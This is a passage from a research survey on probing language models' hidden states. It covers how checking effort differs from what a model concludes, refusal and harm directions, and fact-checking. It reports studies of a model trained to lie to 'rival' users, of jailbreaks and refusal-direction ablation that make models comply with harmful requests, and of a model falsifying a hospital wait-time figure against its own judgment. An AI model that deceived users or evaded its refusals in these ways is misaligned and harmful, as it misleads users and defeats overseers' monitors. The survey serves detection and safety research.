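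The closest experiment gives a reason to doubt that the analogy fits well. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven language models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard condition had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other, which is a 10% imbalance. The number of reasoning tokens depended far more on how many letters there were than on the size of the imbalance. The imbalance should have had a large effect if the models had weighed evidence until it was clear enough. In the transcripts that Xue and colleagues examined, the models recounted the letters. If fact checks work the same way, their length will partly reflect the length of the document, and researchers will need to balance document length too.

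Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, did fit a joint model of accuracy and length, using more than 80 open models and four sets of mathematics problems. Each language model has an ability θ and a speed τ. For a given problem,

chance of a right answer = Φ(aθ + b),

log(length) = ω − φτ + noise,

where Φ turns any number into a probability and a, b, ω and φ describe the problem (this a has nothing to do with boundaries). A further parameter measures the correlation between ability and speed. More able models turned out to be slower, meaning that they wrote longer chains of thought. Xu and colleagues chose this approach partly because it doesn't commit to a cognitive mechanism, so it can't show whether a long response came from weak evidence or from caution.

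Xu and colleagues' result is also the opposite of Wang's, in which longer attempts were more often wrong. The two results are compatible because the link between length and success depends on what a study compares. Xu and colleagues compared different models, while Wang compared right and wrong answers from the same model. Among people attempting the same puzzle, Wang found that successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones.

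### Balanced data and transfer

To show convincingly that effort and conclusion are separate, researchers need data in which one varies without the other. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) offers a design they could adapt. Lu tested whether correctness probes detect that an answer is correct or that the model judges it correct, since the two usually agree. Four open models answered each mathematics or film question several times. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model whether each was correct. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

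The useful cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that tracks correctness should score the right answers higher, while one that tracks the model's opinion should score the wrong answers higher. Lu took the average difference between right and wrong answers in one subject as a direction and applied it to these cases in the other subject. The labels used to build the direction contained no information about the model's opinion, but in all eight tests the direction tended to score the wrong, endorsed answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

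The same approach works for effort. Let LR be the average hidden state after long checks that end in rejection, SA the average after short checks that end in acceptance, and LA and SR the averages for the other two combinations. Then

effort direction = ½[(LR − SR) + (LA − SA)],

conclusion direction = ½[(LR − LA) + (SR − SA)].

Each direction averages over the other property. Their sum is LR − SA, the direction researchers would get from data containing only long rejections and short acceptances. In data this unbalanced, the obvious direction therefore mixes effort and conclusion.

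The four groups can still differ in other ways when they are the same size. A short rejection may involve a blatantly harmful request and a long acceptance a borderline one, so a probe could still be detecting how obvious the case was. Sampling several checks of the same request and comparing the long ones with the short ones would reduce this problem. Lu's use of one right and one wrong answer per question serves a similar purpose. Such data are good for diagnosis but don't represent ordinary use, where conflict cases may be rare.

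Balanced data from one task can still contain quirks of that task. A stricter test is to train the probe on one task and apply it, unchanged, to another. When Lu built separate directions for opinion and correctness, the opinion direction transferred between mathematics and film questions in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928 on the conflict cases. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441, so it usually ranked the cases backwards. The gap between the two directions remained after removing the effects of answer length and answer probability.

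Transfer to a new task shows that a probe reads something more general than one dataset's quirks, but not what it reads. A probe that reads length, for example, might transfer very well. To find out what the probe reads, we have to test it on the conflict cases from the new task.

Two-way labels can also cause problems. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested truth probes on 16 open models. Some of the statements were ones a model could not know to be true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses invented place names. Common probes classified such statements as true or false, often with high confidence, and the methods failed to find a reliable direction that transferred. Checks can also be inconclusive. If inconclusive checks run long and researchers label them all as rejections, the labeling itself creates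 a link between effort and conclusion in the data.

### Steering one and measuring the other

Balanced data and transfer only test what a probe can read. To test whether effort and conclusion work separately in the model, researchers have to change each one and measure both:

| Intervention | Length of the check | Share of cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Steer along the effort direction | Should change | Should stay the same |
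| Steer along the conclusion direction | Should stay the same | Should change |

Random directions of the same strength should do neither. Where the table predicts no change, the study needs enough data to rule out a moderate change, because a small experiment can easily miss one.

The table uses the share of cases rejected rather than individual verdicts because more effort can legitimately change a verdict. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the boundary separation from 2 to 4 raises the chance of accepting from 0.88 to 0.98 when the evidence favors acceptance, and lowers it from 0.12 to 0.02 when the evidence favors rejection. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of case, some decisions change but the overall acceptance rate stays at 50%. If steering a model toward more effort instead made it reject more often in both kinds of case, the steering direction would probably represent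 part of the conclusion as well as effort.

A study also has to test whether each probe predicts the other's target. Suppose the effort probe picks up only effort, but the conclusion probe picks up a mixture of conclusion and effort. On balanced data, the effort probe would predict conclusions no better than chance, so the two would look separate. Only the reverse test, using the conclusion probe to predict effort, would reveal the mixture. Such one-way results do occur, for instance between confidence and backtracking (see the section on self-evaluation).

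Lu ran no interventions, so even that careful design leaves open whether the models use the directions it found.

### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

Researchers sometimes support a claim of separation by showing that two directions are nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is close to 0). This is weak evidence, partly because hidden states have so many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. We should therefore expect almost any two directions that are not closely related to be nearly perpendicular.

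Perpendicular directions can also give readings that rise and fall together. If the hidden states were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give identical readings. If the first number tracked effort and the second tracked the conclusion, the data would confound them completely. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that perpendicular directions don't determine whether two readings are statistically independent. Its example uses hidden states spread evenly over a sphere. If the radius is 1, a reading of 0.9 along one direction limits the reading along any perpendicular one to between −0.44 and 0.44.

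Interventions reveal a third problem. If v has length 1 and is perpendicular to r, removing v from a hidden state h leaves the reading along r unchanged:

r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h.

But this holds only at the point of removal. Later layers process the altered hidden state, and their output can differ along r as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this with two perpendicular directions that influenced the same behavior. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that removing either direction leave the other just as strong in every layer. They found pairs of directions that came close to meeting it.

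That standard is a useful addition to the steering test because it can reveal an interaction inside the model that doesn't affect the output. It doesn't replace the test, because two directions could have no effect on each other in the hidden states and still both change how long a check runs.

### When two labels are the same label

In the opening example, long checks usually ended in rejection and short ones in acceptance, but 100 of the 1,000 checks did not fit this pattern. Those exceptions gave the data some information for telling length and rejection apart. Without them, there would have been none. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a controlled game.

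The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user who is either an "ally" or a "rival" then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code that changes every time, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next. The two labels that matter are the true value and the answer the game prescribes.

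| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer give the same labels, so a probe trained only on those trials could be described as a probe for either one. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true value and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

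Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The training labels fit both descriptions equally well, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

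The remedy was to train probes on ally and rival trials together, where the two labels differ. These probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value on the same hidden states, so the information was already there. In four of the reward-trained setups, the old and new directions had a cosine between 0.53 and 0.59, so the new probes weren't simply the old ones reversed, which would give −1. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels.

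Aliasing doesn't always produce a backwards probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value was. Probes trained on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value on rival trials. The ally data are consistent with both readings, and which one a probe learns depends on the model.

A related problem is that training a new probe for each condition can exaggerate how much the model's representations differ between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals. Probes trained afresh on each instruction's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single fixed probe, trained under one further instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed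 one scored 0.986. Fixed probes can fail too. One trained with a stated value fell to 0.282 on a version where the model had to infer the value, while a newly trained probe reached 1.000.

The equivalent remedy for effort and conclusion is to include short rejections and long acceptances in the training data. The opening example had only 50 of each, and a monitor's designers might have even fewer. Jayabahu's remedy has a similar limitation because it needs labeled examples of lying, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying.

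The game is also a limited test of truth probes because the prompt states the value, so a probe may just read a stored copy of it. In a version where Gemma-2-9B had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model lied to rivals only part of the time in that version.

The mixed probe detected the truth better than the ally-trained probe, but steering with its direction had less effect on the model's answers. Adding the mixed direction to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma that was told, rather than trained, to deceive rivals, Jayabahu steered at layer 32 and counted truthful answers on rival trials where the value was 1. The ally-trained direction moved that share between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction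 moved it only between 37% and 52%.

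## Refusal: judging harm, deliberating and declining

When someone asks a chat model for help with a crime, the model should recognize the harm and decline. A model that helps instead may have judged the request harmless, or it may have judged it harmful and helped anyway, and the reply looks the same either way. Researchers have gone further in separating judgment from action for refusal than for most other checks, partly because models sometimes refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones, and these mistakes provide the conflict cases that a good test needs.

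### The single refusal direction

In 2024, refusal seemed to depend on a single direction in a model's hidden states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the direction was computed by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, one model declined because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the direction made the models comply with many harmful instructions that they normally refused.

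The experiment shows that one direction can control refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and seldom refused the harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly always applied to the same instructions, which is close to the perfect aliasing described in the previous section. The direction might have represented harm, the coming refusal, or a mixture of the two. The yoga reply is consistent with all three, since the model declined and also called yoga harmful.

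### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The model has seen the full instruction at both points.

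At the end of the instruction, the hidden states tracked the model's judgment of harm. Harmful instructions that the model went on to accept lay nearer to other harmful instructions, and harmless ones that it went on to refuse lay nearer to other harmless ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, the hidden states grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, so an accepted harmful instruction lay among the accepted harmless ones.

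Zhao and colleagues then compared steering along a harmfulness direction with steering along a refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers needed a question to which a judgment of harm and a tendency to produce refusal words would give different answers. They asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

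| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | Added: No |

The harmfulness direction could move the verdict toward either "Certainly" or "No". The refusal direction pushed it toward "No", even for the bomb request, where "No" means that the request could not cause harm. If both directions had represented harm, adding either one should have favored "Certainly".

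Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without reversing the model's judgment of harm. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because a simple push toward the word "No" would also leave the "No" about the cake unchanged. The test measures only the model's verdict, which can differ from its judgment on safety questions too (see the section on checking facts and calculations).

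*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later found the same separation in gpt-oss, a reasoning model. Harmful and harmless instructions lay about five standard deviations apart on the harmfulness reading, and the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.16. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. The steering results are stronger evidence than these low cosines. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the harm verdicts in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, so most verdicts stayed the same.

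The link from harm to refusal also differed among the four models the paper compared. Refusal appeared to depend on a narrow reading of harm in two models, and it drew on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

### The harm judgment as a safeguard

If a model can judge a request harmful and still comply, a monitor could read the judgment directly. This may be possible with some *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm reading stayed high. Similarly, further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions changed what the models did but had little effect on the harm reading.

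Latent Guard is a detector that classifies a request by whether the model's hidden state resembles those produced by harmful or harmless instructions. It was tested on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply, and it correctly identified 75% of them. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, identified 17.8%. Checking whether Qwen2 refused would have flagged none, since it had complied with them all.

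The comparison is limited because persuasion was one of the categories where Latent Guard did especially well. Every request in that category was also harmful, so the 75% is a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and report that Latent Guard was good at recognizing that these were harmless.

According to *HARC* (2026), some classes of jailbreak suppress the harmfulness signal before the model writes anything. The model may then recognize the harm only while writing the harmful reply. A detector that reads only the prompt would miss these cases, but one that also reads the reply might catch them. Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Safety From Within*, instead improved detection by combining safety-related features from many layers. They report that their detector substantially outperforms leading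 guard models, which use only the last layer.

### More than one refusal direction

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, for example when a question leaves out a necessary detail or a user asks for something a text program can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, covering safety, missing information, limits on what the model can do, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for missing information or limited abilities.

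Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. It refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing context or deflecting more softly. Part of the similarity in refusal rates may be a ceiling effect, because strong steering in any direction makes the model refuse nearly everything.

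Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. The nearly independent pairs of directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, described in the previous section, were also refusal directions. When Joad and colleagues split hidden states into many smaller features, they found a core that most kinds of refusal shared and a long tail of features specific to particular topics or styles.

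### Refusing for lack of knowledge

"I don't know" and "I won't help with that" both decline a request, but they rest on different judgments. The usual test sets for the two kinds of refusal also differ in topic and wording, which makes the refusals hard to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, therefore wrote 213 groups of four closely matched requests. For example, one template is a question about how to find a phone number. The model should decline if the name is invented, because it has no information to answer with, and if the target is real and sensitive, to protect someone's privacy. The other two requests in each group closely match the ones the model should decline, but it should answer them.

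Son and colleagues tested six models: three open ones and a further-trained version of each. They computed one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals, each by comparison with the matching answerable requests. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. For directions of length 1 with cosine c, the shared and type-specific parts have lengths

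shared part = √((1 + c)/2),

type-specific part = √((1 − c)/2).

With c = 0.75, these are about 0.94 and 0.35. The shared part is large, but the rest is not negligible.

This is more agreement than Joad and colleagues found between most of their categories. The closely matched wording may have removed differences in topic that would otherwise make the directions less similar. Choosing the layer with the highest cosine also biases the result upward.

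Transfer between the two kinds of refusal worked better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 81 to 86% accuracy, about as well as it recognized safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals scored 95 to 96% on knowledge but only 58 to 63% on safety, where guessing would score 50%. Perhaps the knowledge probe relied on signs that a name was invented, which would not help when the name is real.

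The type-specific signal became strong only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues translated the directions in those layers into the words they promoted. The shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions promoted words like "presently" on the knowledge side and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. The researchers describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later layers specify the grounds.

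Son and colleagues' probes complicate that order. In the early and middle layers, the knowledge probe already worked very well on knowledge and poorly on safety, so the hidden states contained information about the reason long before the last layers. The late layers may produce the wording of the explanation and not the judgment behind it. Son and colleagues also can't separate a model's judgment that a request calls for refusal from its decision to refuse, because they kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

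Steering could change the reason a model gave for refusing. In one matched pair of requests, adding the knowledge-specific part of the direction made the refusals mention uncertainty more, and adding the safety-specific part made them mention safety more. This is an illustration, not a measured rate, but it is a reason for caution about refusal texts, because a model's explanation can change while the request stays the same.

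Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguity as a third reason to decline, as when a question asks for the release date of the film *Casino Royale* without specifying which version. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for any one of the three reasons (ambiguity, missing knowledge or safety) also affected how often the model declined for the other two, so these directions too have a common component. The researchers computed the directions from pairs of questions that shared a template. Directions from unrelated datasets had weaker effects, which is a practical reason to use the balanced data recommended in the previous section.

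### The missing measure of effort

Most of this work separates whether a model judges a request harmful from whether it refuses, but doesn't separate how hard the model checks from what it concludes. Researchers usually read the hidden states at a fixed token before the reply begins. Requests that the model finds obvious go through the same layers as those it finds borderline, and none of these studies measured whether one kind took more processing than the other.

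A model can also make fairly fine distinctions without any written deliberation. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, switched off reasoning in 24 models and gave them requests for help with gaining power or taking it away. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests where the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% where someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% where the user would take power from someone. The refusal rates followed this order in all 24 models. A count of reasoning tokens would be zero in every case, even though the refusals depended on what the request said.

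### Where reasoning models decide

A model that writes a chain of thought could decide to refuse before the chain begins, partway through it, or just before the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested this on 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five final replies from each chain. One of the four models tested, gpt-oss-20b, also acted as the judge, scoring every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

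If models decided before they began to think, the choice of chain should make no difference. The researchers therefore compared the standard deviation of the scores over all 25 replies to a request with the average standard deviation among replies that followed the same chain:

| Model | All replies to a request | Replies from the same chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
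| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would occur even if the chain had no influence. Suppose 24 replies score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. If we split the replies into five groups of five, the group containing the 1 has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the others have 0, so the average is 0.08. Grouping alone reduces the figure by more than half.

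The effect is still real. If every request that varied looked like this example, the figure for gpt-oss-20b would fall from 0.045 to about 0.018, not to 0.003. Individual requests provide even clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model's action was settled once it had written its chain of thought. It wrote five chains, and all ten new replies from any given chain got the same score, which was 0 for three of the chains and 1 for the other two.

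Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for where this happened. They chose 32 requests per model where the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain, cut each chain after every sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation disappeared early, often after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had similar effects in a second model trained on the outputs of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled more gradually.

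The study didn't measure length, but its results still bear on effort. When the first sentence settles the outcome, the text that follows may look like careful deliberation but has little effect on the action, so counting all of it would overstate the work that went into the decision. More of the text seems to matter in gpt-oss-20b, but it isn't clear why, because the two models differ in both size and training. The study also favored requests where the chain of thought mattered, and many other requests got the same response every time.

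The single-direction account fits reasoning models less well. Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so the intervention affected more than refusal.

### The refusal cliff

Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred the decision from what models wrote. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked an internal signal token by token in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a hidden state and called the probe's output, a probability between 0 and 1, the *refusal score*.

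In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score rose as the model read and thought about a harmful request, then leveled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply, which are the fixed tokens that close the thinking section. Yin and colleagues call this drop the *refusal cliff*. It is larger in deeper layers. Models with better safety results, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

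The drop appears to contribute to the harmful replies. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small number of attention heads that pushed the score down, and switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful outputs to below 10%. They also selected the 700 examples with the largest drops from 40,000 safety examples and trained two distilled DeepSeek models on them. On one set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful reply fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other.

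It is less certain what the score measures before the cliff. Yin and colleagues interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But their probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so the labels for harm and refusal again nearly coincided. A high score during thinking could simply mean that the model recognizes the subject as harmful. The cliff would then resemble what Zhao and colleagues saw in prompts, where the user's last token reflected harm and the formatting tokens reflected what the model was about to do.

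Yamaguchi and colleagues' results make this second interpretation more plausible. In the distilled Llama model, which both studies used, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model would comply. A score that stays high until the end of the thinking would predict compliance poorly, but it could still reflect the model's judgment of harm. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training a probe on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses could test this interpretation directly.

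Yin and colleagues also cut the thinking short and made the models answer at once. The cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, so in these models more thinking about the same harmful request led to fewer refusals. The experiment varied the amount of written deliberation and measured the action, along with a score that mixes action and judgment, so it can't establish whether the judgment of harm changed as well. An interrupted chain of thought may also differ from one that the model would have kept short on its own.

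### More deliberation on the same request

No published study appears to have varied the length of safety reasoning on the same harmful requests while measuring the harm judgment and the refusal separately. One practical obstacle is that models may not reason for the length requested. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases, asked models to think within limits of 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens under all three limits, and DeepSeek's R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Researchers who recorded only the requested limits could conclude that effort makes no difference when effort had hardly changed.

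Switching reasoning on or off is a cruder comparison. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the form of refusals in four pairs of standard and reasoning modes. Features such as apologies and appeals to ethics differed between modes by an average of only 2.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B changed more. With reasoning on, its refusals without any explanation fell from 18% to 9%, and its refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75% to 83%. The other pairs didn't show the same shifts. These figures don't show whether reasoning changed which requests the models refused.

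In a related comparison, Itai and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-4B had nearly the same pattern of effects with thinking on or off. The correlation between the two modes was 0.94 for how often the model declined when it should and 0.93 for how often it declined when it should have answered. The directions therefore seem to control declining in both modes, though thinking may still change the response to individual requests.

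Some of the earlier research that Yamaguchi and colleagues review found that more computation at the time of answering made models harder to attack, but other studies found that a reasoning model's own deliberation could lead it to comply. The content of the deliberation may therefore matter more than its length.

The clearest test of that idea concerns moral choices, not refusals. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested models on 248 scenarios in which breaking a rule would bring some advantage. Claude wrote half of them and GPT the other half. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if the average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. The model is asked, in separate calls, which option Dana should choose and what it would do as Dana. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true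 figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

On a subset of scenarios chosen using its own actions, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. The model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter, so this comparison also reflects a difference in effort. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also had the model judge with a single letter. With written effort equal, the model still put more probability on the wrong option when acting than when judging, by 0.084 under pressure and 0.055 when nothing was at stake. The gap was smaller on this measure, but the difference in effort didn't fully explain it.

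Reblitz-Richardson then had models reason before acting. In OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models with a clear gap between judgment and action, reasoning about the stakes moved the action back toward the model's own judgment. Reasoning about a non-moral task of the same length moved it less, so the difference must come from the content of the reasoning. The judgment was the reference against which the action was measured, so this result concerns the action.

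More deliberation didn't always lead to the kinder choice. In a separate set of scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. After reasoning, OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b moved away from the option that protected that person and toward following the rule. Llama-3.1 also moved away from the protective option, but toward contacting the person who could give approval, and its shift was about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios.

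## Checking facts and calculations

A model can only reject a false claim if something leads it to examine the claim. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) argues that missing information in the input often prompts this, so models are more likely to question a problem that gives them nothing to calculate with than one with a made-up number.

### Usable and useless premises

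Madiraju added to each question in a set of school-level word problems one premise that the problem did not support. One question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars. The model replied that it could not determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

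The experiment had a two-by-two design. The premise was either usable, because it supplied a number, or inert, and it concerned either a person in the problem or somebody new. The second comparison shows whether models were reacting to an unfamiliar name. Each of the four combinations had 150 items. A program counted a response as flagged if it contained a phrase such as "cannot be determined":

| Model | Person in the problem: inert | Usable | New person: inert | Usable |
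|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 69.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 92.0% | 84.0% |

Usable premises lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised the share of responses that gave an answer by 9 to 37 points. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it didn't disappear.

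One objection is that accepting a user's premise is reasonable. If someone says that Jones charges $3, it is cooperative to calculate with $3, and nobody had told the models to rely only on the original problem. Anyone who accepts a usable premise can answer the question with it, which isn't true of a birthplace. Madiraju grants this and concludes only that models check more readily when usable material is missing, not that they fail a check they were asked to make.

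Even that conclusion goes a little beyond the measurements. Whether a response flags a problem depends on both whether the model checked and what it concluded. A model that noticed the price was unsupported and decided to accept it would produce the same "$42" as a model that never considered whether the price was supported.

Two smaller results are harder to explain as cooperation. When the source was a reading passage, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise. Madiraju also altered numbers midway through Gemma-4-E2B's own reasoning, where a wrong value contradicts the problem and no user has vouched for it. The model flagged only 34% of these errors. It recovered the correct answer in 77.5% of cases when a number was missing, which forced it to calculate the number again, but in only 22.5% when the number was wrong and it could carry on without recalculating.

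Asking a model for a check did not guarantee a useful one. When asked whether the answer in a worked solution followed, the four models passed 78 to 99% of solutions that were missing a required step. Some of those passes are defensible, because a reader can often fill in the missing step. But Qwen2.5-3B output only "VALID" for 148 of 150 items, which suggests it hardly distinguished between them.

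### Recognizing a name

With questions about people, films or places, familiarity with the name affects whether a model answers at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

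Each direction d is a possible feature, and the matching a measures how active it is. Most of the a's are zero for any one token, and b is a constant.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. Across all four kinds of name, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

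These features influenced whether the model answered. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction could do the opposite. It led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player, instead of declining. On average, though, this direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

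Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer by default. Features for being unable to answer are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. The model can therefore fail to decline when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact, such as the title of a researcher's paper.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found also affected how Gemma retrieved facts. Certain attention heads normally carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. Steering toward "unknown" reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known names. Because one feature changes both how the model retrieves facts and whether it answers, steering it can't separate how hard the model checks from what it concludes.

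Steering changed the model's stated verdict much less than its action. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name, steering moved the balance between "Yes" and "No" slightly in the expected direction. Without steering, the model leaned toward "Yes" even for names it did not know.

### Comparing numbers without redoing the sum

Researchers can follow a model's check of a calculation in more detail because they know what the model ought to compute. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Some of the solutions contained an error, and the models had to complete a sentence calling the solution valid or invalid.

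The researchers used *activation patching* to trace the check. They ran a model on a solution with an error and on a matching one without the error, copied an internal value from one run into the other, and measured whether the verdict changed. Doing this for every component takes a long time, so they used an approximation that scores all the connections at once. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections, most of them in the middle layers, were enough to reproduce the models' verdicts.

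Some attention heads compare digits. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one such head attended strongly from the digits of the final answer to those of the calculated result when the digits matched, and weakly when they did not. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these *consistency heads*.

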